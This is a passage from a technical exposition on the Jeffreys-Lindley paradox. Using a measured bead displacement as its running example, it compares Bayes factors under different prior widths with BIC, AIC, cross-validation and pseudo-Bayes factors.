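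D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also underlies AIC. Here it measures how far the data have moved and narrowed the distribution of μ. In *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses m_ν*, Hergt, Handley and colleagues (2021) identify the first term as the fit and the second as the Occam penalty. They point out that a parameter that the data tell us nothing about adds no penalty, because its posterior is the same as its prior. AIC would still penalize it by a full unit.

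The table applies the formula to the bead, with n = 100, σ = 1, z = 3 and even prior odds. The average log likelihood is relative to the log likelihood of H0.

| Prior width τ | 95% interval for μ under H1 | Average log likelihood | Divergence | BF01 | Posterior probability of H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.102 to 0.492 | 4.00 | 1.86 | 0.12 | 10% |
| 10σ | 0.104 to 0.496 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 1.1 | 53% |
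| 100σ | 0.104 to 0.496 | 4.00 | 6.41 | 11 | 92% |

As the prior widens, the interval and the fit hardly change. But each time the prior becomes ten times as wide, the divergence of the posterior from the prior rises by about log 10, or 2.3, which multiplies the Bayes factor in favor of the null by nearly ten. A wide prior has a lower density, which cancels out of the estimate but remains in the marginal likelihood, so a vague prior that is harmless in estimation can decide a comparison of models.

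Collecting more data does not remove the dependence. Hu and McEwen (2026) write in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison* that the influence of the prior typically "washes out" of parameter estimates, but the evidence always remains sensitive to it. At any large n, the Bayes factor for τ = 10σ will be about ten times the one for τ = σ. The verdict can still become secure, because with enough data a real displacement changes the Bayes factor by much more than a factor of ten. If 10,000 measurements averaged 0.3, z would be 30, and the Bayes factor would favour H0 only if the prior were more than 10¹⁹³σ wide.

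### Bartlett's result

The wide-prior approximation to the Bayes factor, (τ√n/σ) · exp(−z²/2), grows in proportion to √n when z and τ are fixed, and in proportion to τ when the data are fixed. An analyst can therefore bring the posterior probability of H0 as close to 1 as she likes, whatever the data, by choosing a wide enough prior.

Bartlett published this in his 1957 correction of Lindley's formula. He remarked that it would be natural to make the interval in Lindley's prior infinite, except that this gives the "silly answer" that H0 is certain. Wagenmakers and Ly found the same point in Jeffreys's 1935 paper, where Jeffreys wrote that if the range of possible values had no limit, no number of observations would be enough to infer a difference.

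Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, describe the limit by treating the two models as one prior. Part of its probability sits exactly at zero, and the rest follows a normal distribution with growing variance. As the variance grows, less of the normal part lies in any bounded region. Eventually zero is the only value with appreciable probability that could have produced the data, and the posterior converges to a point mass at zero.

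At a fixed z, the bead's Bayes factor depends on the prior width τ and the sample size n only through nτ²/σ², so doubling τ has the same effect as quadrupling n. Robert regards Bartlett's result and Lindley's as two interpretations of the same mathematics, whereas Lovric insists that they are different phenomena, one about vaguer priors and the other about more data. The algebra supports Robert, but Lovric's distinction is useful for judging remedies, because fixing τ = σ prevents Bartlett's result and not Lindley's.

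### Improper priors

Someone who knows nothing about μ might want a prior with the same density, c, at every point from minus infinity to infinity. No value of c makes the total probability equal to one, so statisticians call such a prior improper. This is harmless in estimation, because c cancels and the posterior for the bead is a normal distribution with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ/√n.

In the Bayes factor, c appears only in the marginal likelihood of H1, so it does not cancel:

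BF01 = (1/c) · √(n/2πσ²) · exp(−z²/2).

For the hundred measurements, this is 0.044/c. With c = 1 the data favour H1 by 23 to 1, and with c = 0.01 they favour H0 by 4.4 to 1. Nothing about the prior makes one value of c the correct one. Agreeing to use c = 1 would still be arbitrary, because c is a density per unit of length. If σ is one micrometre, recording the same measurements in nanometres and keeping c = 1 would multiply the evidence for H1 by a thousand.

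The difficulty does not arise for a parameter that both models contain. If σ were unknown, an analyst could give it the same improper prior under H0 and H1, and the prior's arbitrary constant would multiply both marginal likelihoods and cancel. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* reports a partial justification of this practice by James Berger and colleagues. Robert sees no mathematical or statistical basis for treating a parameter as "the same" in two models, but he accepts that doing so removes the main obstacle to Bayesian testing.

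### The width at which the verdict flips

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, works out the prior width at which the data switch from favouring H1 to favouring H0. Writing k for nτ²/σ², he shows that the Bayes factor equals 1 when

(1 + k) · ln(1 + k) = z²k.

If |z| > 1, this equation has exactly one positive solution, because BF01 starts at 1 when the prior has no width, falls to a minimum at k = z² − 1, and then rises without limit. With n = 100, the verdict flips at τ = 9.00σ for z = 3, 2.26σ for z = 2.5, and 0.64σ for z = 1.96.

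Lovric presents this as a new paradox within Bayesian inference, rather than a conflict between Bayesians and frequentists. In one example, 5,000 measurements give z = 1.96. A prior with τ = 0.05σ yields a Bayes factor of 0.62, and one with τ = 2σ yields 20.7. He concludes that a Bayes factor cannot be a summary of the data alone, since Bayesians can disagree about which hypothesis these measurements favour, while all frequentists would compute the same p-value from them.

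The reversal follows from Bartlett's result. If some prior favours H1, and widening it eventually favours H0, the data must be neutral at some width in between. Lovric's equation is the break-even equation for z from the Lindley paradox, solved for τ instead. With τ = σ and z = 1.96, the test and the Bayes factor already disagree at n = 100, although Lovric contrasts his paradox with Lindley's by saying that Lindley's requires a sample size approaching infinity. His two Bayesians are not testing identical hypotheses in every sense, because they expect different displacements if H0 is false.

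He adds a proof that there is only one flip, and a convenient way to report how fragile a result is. For large z, the flip occurs at a prior width of roughly (σ/√n) · exp(z²/2). Reversing a result with z = 5 and n = 100 would require a prior about 27,000σ wide, which few people would defend.

The Bayes factor reaches its minimum, |z| · exp[−(z² − 1)/2], at k = z² − 1, so no normal prior centred on zero can give H1 more support than this. The limit is about 18 to 1 in favour of H1 for z = 3, and only 2.1 to 1 for z = 1.96. Narrowing the prior can therefore strengthen the evidence against H0 only up to this limit, whereas widening it can weaken the evidence indefinitely.

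### Jeffreys's default priors

Jeffreys concluded that a test needs a different prior from the flat one he used for estimation. He argued that merely suggesting that a parameter is zero implies some presumption that it is fairly small. To test a normal mean, he used a Cauchy distribution with scale σ, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. When σ is also unknown, the heavy tails allow the evidence against H0 to grow without limit as the estimate becomes more extreme.

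Popular software for Bayesian tests uses the same distribution with a scale of about 0.707σ. Robert objected in 2016 that the need for heavy tails does not determine the scale, which "has no particular reason to be set to 1" (quoted by Lovric). Lovric found that with z = 2 and n = 50, the Bayes factor is about 0.9 for a scale of 0.6σ, 1.00 for 0.707σ and 1.3 for σ.

This shows that the default is a convention, but the example is not a strong objection to it. Bayes factors of 0.9 and 1.3 both mean the data hardly distinguish between the hypotheses. For the bead with z = 3, scales of 0.707σ and σ give similar Bayes factors, 0.12 and 0.15. A shared convention also prevents researchers from choosing a width to suit their data. The more serious objection is that one scale cannot suit every field. Where real effects are around 0.05σ, a default of 0.707σ will heavily penalize most of them.

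### The unit-information prior and BIC

Another way to fix the width is to give the prior as much information as one observation contains. For the bead, this means a normal prior with τ = σ. BIC, a criterion the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, is closely related to this unit-information prior, although its formula contains no prior.

To derive it, suppose n is large, so that the likelihood is a narrow normal curve and the prior is nearly constant across it. The area under the curve is its height times √(2π) · σ/√n. Multiplying by the prior density at x̄ and taking logarithms gives

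log marginal likelihood ≈ maximum log likelihood − ½ log n + log[√(2π) · σ · prior density at x̄].

The last term settles down to a constant as n grows, and Schwarz's criterion omits it. Each additional parameter contributes another ½ log n. On the scale we used for AIC, where lower is better,

BIC = −(maximum log likelihood) + (K/2) · log n,

where K is the number of fitted parameters. The difference in BIC between H1 and H0 approximates the logarithm of BF01. For the bead it gives BF01 ≈ √n · exp(−z²/2) = 0.111, and the exact value for τ = σ is 0.117.

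The term that BIC omits contains the prior width. For a normal prior centred on zero, it equals −log(τ/σ) − x̄²/2τ². If τ = σ and the estimate is small compared with σ, the term is close to zero, so BIC is accurate for a unit-information prior. An analyst who uses BIC to avoid choosing a prior therefore implicitly assumes this one. If τ = 10σ, the term is about −2.3. The BIC penalty at n = 100 is ½ log 100, which is also about 2.3, so BIC applies only half of the correct penalty for this wider prior.

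Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, reach a similar conclusion for normal linear models with any fixed number of parameters. They define a model's flexibility as the log of the ratio of posterior to prior density at the fitted value. This is the exact penalty when fit is measured at that value. The difference between flexibility and the BIC penalty converges to a constant that is generally not zero. They warn against substituting BIC for flexibility, partly because BIC relies on a roughly normal posterior, which many modern models do not have.

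It is also unclear what counts as one observation. Suppose each of the hundred measurements of the bead is an average of ten camera exposures. An analyst who counts exposures has n = 1,000, and the standard deviation of one observation is √10 times as large. The sample mean, its standard error and the p-value are unchanged, but √n rises from 10 to 31.6, so the BIC approximation to BF01 rises from 0.11 to 0.35. An observation is even harder to define for correlated data, such as test scores of pupils in the same schools, because an extra pupil from a school already in the sample adds less information than a pupil from a new school.

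### A prior that narrows with n

Bartlett proposed that the prior width should depend on the planned sample size. Researchers who expect a small effect plan to take many observations, so he suggested making the width proportional to 1/√n. For example, if τ = 3σ/√n, then nτ²/σ² is always 9 and the Bayes factor becomes

BF01 = √10 · exp(−0.45z²).

The Bayes factor no longer depends on the sample size. A result with z = 1.96 gives BF01 = 0.56 whether n is a hundred or a million, so Lindley's conflict disappears.

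The drawback is that H0 can never gain strong support. Even if the sample mean is exactly zero, BF01 is √10, or 3.2, so from even odds the probability of H0 cannot exceed 76%. As n grows, H1 comes to mean that the bead moved by a smaller and smaller amount, so it becomes more like H0. Wagenmakers and Ly regard this as the main objection, because Jeffreys held that a theory of scientific investigation must allow a moderate amount of evidence to establish any clearly stated hypothesis. They add that sample sizes often reflect funding, the ease of recruiting people online or the importance of the topic, none of which indicates the size of the effect. An observational study may have no planned sample size.

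Jeffreys had rejected the same idea in 1937 because it makes the prior depend on how many measurements an investigator takes. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) looks for a single prior that gives z the same distribution at every n, and finds that it must be improper. Cutting off its ends makes it proper but only delays the dependence on sample size.

### Using part of the data to set the prior

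An improper prior usually becomes a proper posterior after a few observations. Berger and Luis Pericchi's intrinsic Bayes factor makes use of this. The analyst updates an improper prior on a small training sample and uses the result as the prior for the remaining data. For the bead, one measurement is enough. If x₁ is that measurement, dividing the Bayes factor for all the data by the one for x₁ alone gives

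BF01 = √n · exp[−(z² − x₁²/σ²)/2].

The arbitrary constant c has cancelled, but BF01 still depends on which measurement goes first. With n = 100 and z = 3, BF01 is 0.11 if x₁ = 0 and 0.82 if x₁ = 2σ. The intrinsic Bayes factor therefore averages over all possible training samples, and there is more than one way to average. If the hundred measurements are scattered as a normal distribution would predict, averaging the Bayes factors in favour of H1 gives a BF01 of about 0.16, and averaging their logarithms gives about 0.19.

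Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor avoids choosing a training sample. It raises the whole likelihood to a small power b and uses the result to train the prior. For the bead this gives

BF01 = (1/√b) · exp[−(1 − b)z²/2].

With b = 1/n, which corresponds to one observation's worth of training, BF01 is 0.116, almost the same as for τ = σ. With b = 0.1, it is 0.055, so BF01 now depends on the choice of b instead of the choice of τ.

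If b shrinks like 1/n, the factor in front is √n, and Lindley's conflict remains. If b stays at 0.1, the conflict disappears but BF01 cannot exceed √10, just as with Bartlett's narrowing prior. Lovric is therefore right that intrinsic and fractional Bayes factors address vague priors but not the effect of sample size. Training on nearly all the data gives pseudo-Bayes factors, which behave more like AIC.

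### Robert's reading and the mixture alternative

Robert thinks the important lesson of the Lindley paradox is about improper priors. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* he argues that it means little to hold z fixed while n grows. If H0 is true, z keeps varying like a standard normal variable, and if H0 is false, z grows without limit, so a Bayes factor with a fixed proper prior eventually favours the true hypothesis in either case. He doesn't find Bartlett's result paradoxical either, because someone who is completely indecisive about μ under H1 has given no reason to prefer H1 to a definite value, and so should not choose H1.

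Robert still wants tests that work with little prior information. In 1993 he proposed adjusting the prior odds as the prior for μ widens. The odds on H0 would equal the density of H1's prior at zero, which falls like 1/τ and so cancels the growth of the Bayes factor. For a single measurement with z = 1.96 and σ = 1, this gives H0 a posterior probability of 5.5%, close to the p-value. He later called the construction flawed, because one can change a density at a single point without changing the distribution. The odds would also change with the units of μ, as they do with an improper prior.

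He has since favoured scoring rules that compare models by their predictions and do not depend on c. One such rule uses only the slope and curvature of the log predictive density, and multiplying a density by a constant leaves both unchanged. But the theory has no threshold for how large a difference in scores should count as decisive.

In 2014, Kaniav Kamary, Robert and others proposed replacing the test with an estimate. Their method embeds both models in a mixture, so each measurement of the bead would come from H0's distribution with probability α and from H1's with probability 1 − α. The analyst estimates α along with μ, and a posterior concentrated near α = 1 supports H0. The method avoids prior probabilities for the models and permits an improper prior on parameters they share.

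The mixture helps less with the bead, because μ appears only in H1. The mixture's likelihood includes a term for the case where all the measurements came from H0's distribution. That term doesn't involve μ, so its integral over a flat prior is infinite. With a proper but very wide prior, the same term dominates and pushes the estimate of α towards 1, which is Bartlett's result again. A displacement of 0.3σ is also too small for a hundred measurements to determine α well. A mixture with α = 0 and μ = 0.3σ fits them about as well as one with α = 0.5 and μ = 0.6σ.

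### Is the penalty fair?

Many Bayesians think that none of these repairs is necessary, because a wide prior is a real claim about μ and should count against H1 if the data fit it poorly. Someone who sets τ = 100σ is claiming that if the bead moved, there is a 95% chance that it moved by more than 6σ. A sample mean of 0.3σ is then very surprising, since the probability of a mean that close to zero is 0.24% under this version of H1. The probability of a mean at least that far from zero under H0 is 0.27%. The data fit both hypotheses poorly, so it is reasonable not to favor H1 just because H0 has a small p-value.

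Wagenmakers and Ly add that people usually call a prior too wide only after they have seen the data. If an analyst could always narrow the prior after seeing a small estimate, no data could ever count against H1.

MacKay says that Bayesians "make no apologies" for the dependence on assumptions, since no inference is possible without them. He illustrates the penalty with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits both the rule "add 4" and a cubic formula with fractional coefficients perfectly. He finds that the sequence favours "add 4" by about forty million to one, assuming a plausible range of values for the numbers in each rule. Other ranges would change the figure but hardly the verdict. He expects such details to matter less in larger problems, where Occam factors are more extreme. This is less reassuring for the bead, where there is only one parameter and the choice between 1σ and 100σ reverses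 the answer.

The defence also assumes that the analyst believes the prior. Many people choose a wide prior to express ignorance, and this works well enough in estimation. According to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), it is a common fallacy that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge, and Bartlett's result is paradoxical only to those who accept that fallacy. An analyst who reuses a convenient estimation prior in a test therefore penalizes H1 for a claim about the parameter that the analyst never meant to make.

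For this reason, Hu and McEwen recommend recalculating the evidence under several reasonable priors. This can take a lot of computing time for complex models, but their method reuses the results of one analysis, which cut the time by a factor of up to 6,000 in a cosmological example. For the bead, the formula is enough. If the experimenter knows that the disturbance could not have moved the bead more than a few σ, she can rule out prior widths above 9σ. Widths from 0.1σ to 3σ all favour H1, by between 3 and 18 to 1. If z were 1.96 instead of 3, the verdict would flip at 0.64σ, and the same knowledge would not settle the verdict because it allows widths on both sides of that value.

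## Where do AIC and cross-validation fall between the two?

An experimenter who doesn't know how wide to make the prior could use earlier measurements to set its width. LaMont and Wiggins imagine an experimenter, Gwen, who is studying the bead after her coworker Tom has measured its displacement. Gwen starts with a flat prior for μ, updates it on Tom's measurements, and uses the result as her prior under H1. Her marginal likelihood is then the probability of her data under H1 trained on Tom's data. It equals the marginal likelihood of all the measurements divided by that of Tom's alone, so the arbitrary height of the flat prior cancels.

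O'Hagan called this kind of comparison a partial Bayes factor. In the intrinsic Bayes factor, Tom contributes just one measurement. LaMont and Wiggins found that as Tom's share grows, the penalty for the extra parameter falls from roughly that of BIC to that of AIC.

### Deriving the penalty

Suppose Gwen and Tom have n measurements between them and use some to train H1 and the rest to test its predictions. Let ν be the ratio of test measurements to training measurements. With a single split, the result would depend on which measurements happened to be in the test part, so LaMont and Wiggins average the log probability of the test part over every possible split with the same ν, and scale the average up to n measurements. This is a form of cross-validation, which means testing a model on data left out of its training.

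Averaging over all splits is slow, but for the bead we can calculate what the average should be. With a flat prior, the marginal likelihood of m measurements is proportional to their maximum likelihood divided by √m. Dividing the value for all n measurements by the value for the training part gives

log probability of test part = (max. log likelihood of all data) − (max. log likelihood of training part) − ½ log(1 + ν),

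because n is 1 + ν times the size of the training part.

Each maximum log likelihood exceeds the log likelihood of the true displacement by one half on average, as we saw in deriving AIC. The two halves cancel in the subtraction. H1 therefore predicts the test part worse than the true displacement would, by ½ log(1 + ν) on average. Scaling this loss up to n measurements multiplies it by 1 + 1/ν. The maximum log likelihood of all the data is also too high by one half, so the total penalty for one parameter is ½[1 + (1 + 1/ν) log(1 + ν)]. For K parameters, in large samples and well-behaved models, it is

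penalty = (K/2)[1 + (1 + 1/ν) log(1 + ν)].

If the test part is tiny, log(1 + ν) is close to ν, so the product in the brackets approaches 1 and the penalty approaches K, which is the AIC penalty. The exact size of a small test part hardly matters. With a hundred measurements, leaving out one at a time gives a penalty of 1.003 per parameter, and leaving out ten gives 1.027.

At the other extreme, H1 is trained on one measurement and predicts the other n − 1. The penalty is then about (K/2)(log n + 1). BIC's penalty is (K/2) log n, which leaves out the constant K/2. This constant becomes small relative to log n as n grows, but for one parameter it always changes the evidence by a factor of 1.65. With no training data, ν and the penalty are infinite, and H0 is favored regardless of the data, as Bartlett found.

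### The significance level each rule implies

Estimating μ freely raises the log likelihood by z²/2, so each rule selects H1 if z²/2 exceeds its penalty. Each rule therefore sets a threshold on z, which implies a significance level α.

| Rule | Penalty for μ | Threshold on z | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC (ν close to 0) | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.157 |
| Train on 90% | 1.03 | 1.43 | 0.152 |
| Train on half | 1.19 | 1.54 | 0.122 |
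| Train on 10% | 1.78 | 1.89 | 0.059 |
| BIC, n = 100 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 0.032 |
| Train on 1 of 100 | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.017 |
| BIC, n = 10,000 | 4.61 | 3.03 | 0.0024 |
| Train on 1 of 10,000 | 5.11 | 3.20 | 0.0014 |

AIC's threshold is √2 at any sample size, and BIC's is √(log n). The usual 5% test, with its threshold of 1.96, lies between them if n is at least 47. The test corresponds to ν = 13 on this scale, or training on one measurement in every fourteen. So for a single parameter, AIC is on the same side of the Lindley paradox as the significance test, but it favors H1 on weaker evidence. At z = 1.7, for example, AIC selects H1 although the test does not reject H0.

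AIC's implied α falls as H1 gains extra parameters. If H0 is true, twice the gain in log likelihood from K extra parameters follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with mean K and standard deviation √(2K). AIC prefers H1 only if this quantity exceeds 2K, and the distance from K to 2K grows faster than the standard deviation. The implied α is 0.157 for one extra parameter, 0.092 for four, 0.051 for seven, 0.042 for eight and 0.005 for twenty, so AIC is stricter than a 5% test from eight onwards. LaMont and Wiggins point out that a test can therefore reject H0 before the larger model predicts better.

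### Why the marginal likelihood depends on early predictions

We can see how AIC and BIC differ by using H1 to predict the measurements one at a time. After m measurements, its prediction of the next one loses ½ log(1 + 1/m) on average relative to a prediction from the true displacement, or about 1/(2m). From the second measurement to the nth, these losses add up to exactly ½ log n, which is BIC's penalty. With n = 100, half of the total comes from predicting measurements 2 to 10, when there are few earlier measurements to estimate the displacement from. AIC counts only the loss at the current sample size, which is about 1/(2n) per measurement, or ½ over n measurements. This is half of AIC's penalty, and the other half corrects for overfitting.

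Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved a general version of this. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of n terms, one for each p from 1 to n. Each term is the average log probability of a left-out observation, taken over every possible way of leaving out p observations. The last term, where p = n, uses no training data, so it measures only how well the analyst chose the prior. The last tenth of the terms use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

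Fong and Holmes propose scoring predictions only after training on perhaps 10% or 50% of the data. They tried this on 100 simulated points scattered around a line with a slope of 0.5. The log marginal likelihood favoured a line over a constant by 2.6 when the prior variance for the slope was 1, but favoured the constant by 2.0 when the variance was 10,000. When they trained on half the data and rescaled the score to the full sample, the score favoured the line by about 3.5 with either prior.

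Fong and Holmes also proved that the log predictive probability is the only scoring rule, within a broad class, whose total over all the data never depends on their order. An analyst who skips the early terms, which cover the training part, keeps this property only for a given division of the data and so has to average over many divisions.

### AIC as the slope of the log evidence

In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017), LaMont and Wiggins explicitly link the marginal likelihood to AIC. Removing one measurement changes the log marginal likelihood by exactly the log probability of that measurement given the rest. The average of this change over all n measurements is the slope of the log marginal likelihood with respect to sample size. Multiplying the slope by n gives the leave-one-out score, which AIC approximates. Their earlier paper on the paradox summarizes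 this as "AIC is the derivative of BIC".

Suppose the bead moved by 0.05σ and a Bayesian uses τ = σ. Over repeated samples, z² averages 1 + 0.0025n. Substituting this average into AIC and the log Bayes factor gives the expected support for H1, with negative values favouring H0.

| n | H1's expected advantage under AIC | Expected log Bayes factor for H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.38 | −1.69 |
| 400 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
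| 1,000 | 0.75 | −1.71 |
| 2,770 | 2.96 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 8.39 |

The AIC column is n times the slope of the Bayes factor column. That slope is zero where the Bayes factor is at its minimum, so AIC switches to H1 at about the sample size where the Bayes factor most strongly supports H0. By the formula, AIC switches at n = 400 and the Bayes factor reaches its minimum at n = 398, where it typically favours H0 by 7.4 to 1. The Bayes factor does not favour H1 until about n = 2,770. The 5% test again switches between the two, at about n = 1,140, where the average z² reaches 1.96².

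The earlier estimate of 3,200 for the same Bayes factor took z to be exactly 0.05√n and ignored the scatter, which adds 1 to the average of z². Both calculations describe typical behaviour, but individual samples vary. At n = 400, for example, AIC chooses H1 in only about 35% of samples.

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this delay the catch-up phenomenon. They compared two models that predict each character in the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, a simpler one that uses the preceding character and a more complex one that uses the preceding two. The simpler model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits in total log probability. The more complex model predicted better from then on, but the Bayes factor did not favour it until about 310,000 characters, when it had made up the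 deficit. Van Erven and colleagues attribute the delay to the assumption that one model is best at every sample size. They propose a prior over sequences of models, which allows a switch when the more complex model starts to predict better.

The choice of prior shifts the Bayes factor curve up or down without changing its slope, as LaMont and Wiggins say, but only if the prior is wide. With τ = 10σ, the minimum stays at about n = 400, but the support for H0 there grows to 74 to 1 and the switch to H1 comes at about n = 4,800. With τ = 0.1σ, the minimum moves to n = 200, where the Bayes factor is nearly neutral. With τ = 0.05σ, the same size as the true displacement, the expected log Bayes factor favours H1 from the first measurement, long before AIC does. The delay in the example is long because the typical displacement under the prior is about twenty times the real one.

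### Pseudo-Bayes factors

LaMont and Wiggins recommend that Bayesians keep their usual methods for estimating parameters but compare models with a pseudo-Bayes factor, holding out a small part of the data for testing. The usual version leaves out one measurement at a time. It multiplies the n probabilities of the left-out measurements under H0, does the same under H1, and takes the ratio. Seymour Geisser and William Eddy introduced it in 1979. According to *Convergence of Pseudo-Bayes Factors in Forward and Inverse Regression Problems* (2020), they wanted to bring cross-validation into Bayesian model selection rather than solve the problems of the Bayes factor.

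For the bead with a flat prior, the log of the pseudo-Bayes factor in favour of H1 is

z²/2 − (n/2) log[n/(n − 1)] − s²/2σ²,

where s² is the sample variance. If s² is close to σ², the last two terms together subtract about 1, as in AIC. The hundred measurements with z = 3 favour H1 by 33 to 1, compared with 8.6 to 1 for the Bayes factor with τ = σ. A result with z = 1.96 favours H1 by 2.5 to 1 in any reasonably large sample, whereas the Bayes factor favours H0 by 14.7 to 1 when n = 10,000.

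Gelfand and Dey (1993), in *Bayesian Model Choice*, had already concluded that pseudo-Bayes factors do not suffer from the Lindley paradox. One approximation gave them a penalty of one half per parameter, and they noted that another, by the statistician Mervyn Stone, gives AIC's penalty of one. The exact formula for the bead agrees with Stone's approximation. The approximation that gives one half ignores a factor for each measurement. Each factor is close to 1, but the product of all n lowers the log by another half.

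The main objection is that a pseudo-Bayes factor can never strongly support H0. If the sample mean is exactly zero, the factor favours H0 by only about 2.7 to 1, however many measurements there are. That would turn prior odds of 1 to 1 into a 73% probability of H0. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, give three examples in which an infinite data set agrees perfectly with a simple model, yet leave-one-out supports the model only modestly. After three commentaries, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, concluded that such methods do not suit the aims of mathematical psychology.

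The bound makes sense if the aim is prediction. With a million measurements averaging zero, H1 predicts the next measurement from an estimate that is almost certainly within a few thousandths of σ of the truth. H0 makes nearly identical predictions, so there is little reason to prefer either model for prediction. But someone who wants to know whether the bead moved has a million measurements consistent with no movement, and would expect them to favor H0 by more than 2.7 to 1.

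Researchers also disagree about whether a pseudo-Bayes factor uses the data properly. LaMont and Wiggins say that cross-validation does not use the data twice, because no measurement is in both the training part and the test part of the same split. But across the splits, each measurement helps to predict all the others and is predicted from them. The product of these predictions is not the probability of the data under any single prior. In *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference* (2010), Gelman, Robert and Rousseau criticize Geisser and Eddy's product for its extensive use of the data, and recommend changing the prior or the model when the Bayes factor is undefined.

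### Loss of resolution

LaMont and Wiggins describe the disadvantage of the Bayes factor as a loss of resolution, meaning that a displacement must be larger to be detected. With 10,000 measurements, the smallest sample mean that leads to H1 is 0.014σ for AIC, 0.020σ for a 5% test and 0.030σ for a Bayes factor with τ = σ. They point out that biophysicists routinely pay thousands of dollars more for a microscope objective with a numerical aperture of 1.49 instead of 1.4, which nominally improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 6%. It seems odd to pay for that improvement and then lose much more than 6% in the analysis.

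The comparison is only partly fair, because a better lens reduces the noise and so can lower both kinds of error at once. Lowering the threshold on z detects more real displacements but also reports more false ones. AIC detects smaller movements than the 5% test, but it chooses H1 for 16% of the beads that stayed put, compared with 5% for the test. A threshold of zero would give perfect resolution in this sense, but it would be useless because it would report a displacement for every bead. Whether the Bayes factor wastes information therefore depends on how common real displacements are, how large they tend to be, and how serious each kind of error is.

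Their other argument is about agreement between analysts. Gwen might set the width of her prior by the length of the sample chamber, by the microscope's field of view, or by how far the bead could diffuse during the disturbance. These choices are all sensible, but they give different Bayes factors. Using Tom's data doesn't fully solve this, because the result still depends on how many measurements are used for training. With 10,000 measurements, the required z is 3.20 if one is used for training and 1.54 if half are. Different choices lead to nearly the same penalty only if the test part is small. LaMont and Wiggins think that a measure of evidence should not depend on such choices unless someone has measured the prior or prepared the sample so that the prior is known.

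They concede that the ordinary Bayes factor is right if the displacement is known to come from the distribution used as the prior. Predictions based on that distribution then have the lowest expected loss however the data are divided, and the preference for H0 reflects real knowledge. Suppose a laboratory has disturbed thousands of similar beads and found that about half did not move and the others moved by amounts with a standard deviation of σ. A sample mean of 0.0196σ from 10,000 measurements should then leave the experimenter 94% sure that this bead did not move, although z = 1.96 and both AIC and the test favor H1. Their case against the Bayes factor applies to priors that analysts adopt for convenience.

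Users of cross-validation want to know how well a model predicts data from the true distribution, but they use the observed data in place of that distribution. *Some Bayesian predictive approaches to model selection* shows that arguments for predictive optimality that rely on this substitution can be misleading.

### Aitkin's double use of the data

In 1991, Murray Aitkin proposed a more radical way to remove the prior. His posterior Bayes factor averages the likelihood over the posterior instead of the prior, so H1 is trained on all the data and then tested on the same data. Gelman and colleagues show that this average equals the marginal likelihood of the data counted twice, divided by the marginal likelihood of the data counted once. This ratio measures how well H1, after training, would predict an exact copy of the data.

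For the bead with a flat prior, the average is the maximum likelihood divided by √2, a penalty of ½ log 2, or 0.35. LaMont and Wiggins explain that this is too low because even predictions made with the true displacement would need a penalty of 0.5, the average amount by which the maximum log-likelihood exceeds the log-likelihood at the true displacement. Aitkin's method therefore rates the fitted model as a better predictor than the true displacement. It chooses H1 when z is above 0.83, which happens 40% of the time if the bead never moved.

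The posterior Bayes factor also cannot give H0 more than weak support. *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by Wagenmakers and Gronau, illustrates this with a general law such as "all ravens are black". H0 sets the probability that a raven is black to 1, and H1 gives that probability a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After n ravens, all black, the ordinary Bayes factor in favour of the law is n + 1. Aitkin's posterior Bayes factor is (2n + 1)/(n + 1), which is 1.83 after five ravens and never reaches 2. It stays this low because H1, after training on black ravens alone, puts nearly all its probability on values close to 1 and is almost identical to H0.

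Aitkin (1997) later proposed recalibrating p-values, AIC and posterior Bayes factors by using the posterior distribution of the likelihood ratio. For the bead, the displacements that fit the data worse than zero does are those outside the range from 0 to 2x̄. With a flat prior, their posterior probability is exactly the two-sided p-value. So the p-value is also the posterior probability, assuming H1, that zero fits the data better than the true displacement does. Gelman and colleagues object that a Bayesian comparison of two models needs a joint distribution for the parameters of both, which Aitkin's method does not provide. In the bead problem, where H0 has no parameter, a simpler objection is that this probability is calculated assuming H1, so it cannot be the probability of H0.

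### Does the threshold identify the school?

LaMont and Wiggins classify a decision rule as frequentist if its threshold on z is the same at every sample size, and as Bayesian if the threshold depends on n. This groups AIC with the 5% test and BIC with the Bayes factor, which matches how the rules behave in the Lindley paradox. Cross-validation can fall in either group, depending on how the data are split. If half the data are always used for training, the threshold is 1.54 for any n, but if only one measurement is ever used, the threshold rises without limit as n grows.

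But it gives odd results as a definition of the two schools. Bartlett's narrowing prior, with τ = 3σ/√n, is a proper probability distribution that the analyst updates by Bayes' theorem. Its Bayes factor is neutral at z = 1.60 whatever the sample size, so the analysis counts as frequentist. Lindley's 1953 tests have a threshold that rises with n, so they count as Bayesian, although he was a frequentist when he derived them. AIC counts as frequentist even though its users never choose an error rate.

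LaMont and Wiggins's own later proposal is another difficult case. Their 2017 paper constructs a prior by counting how many displacements the data could tell apart, and giving each distinguishable displacement about the same weight as the whole of H0. For the bead, in large samples, this is a flat prior with density √(n/2πσ²)/e. If we put this value in place of the arbitrary constant c in the Bayes factor for an improper prior, we get

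BF01 = exp(1 − z²/2),

which is exactly AIC's comparison. They tested the method on 20 simulated observations from each of five models, including a normal distribution with no free parameters. With conventional uninformative priors, the parameter-free model had a posterior probability of 1 whichever model had produced the data. With the new prior, the model that had produced the data came out on top in all five cases.

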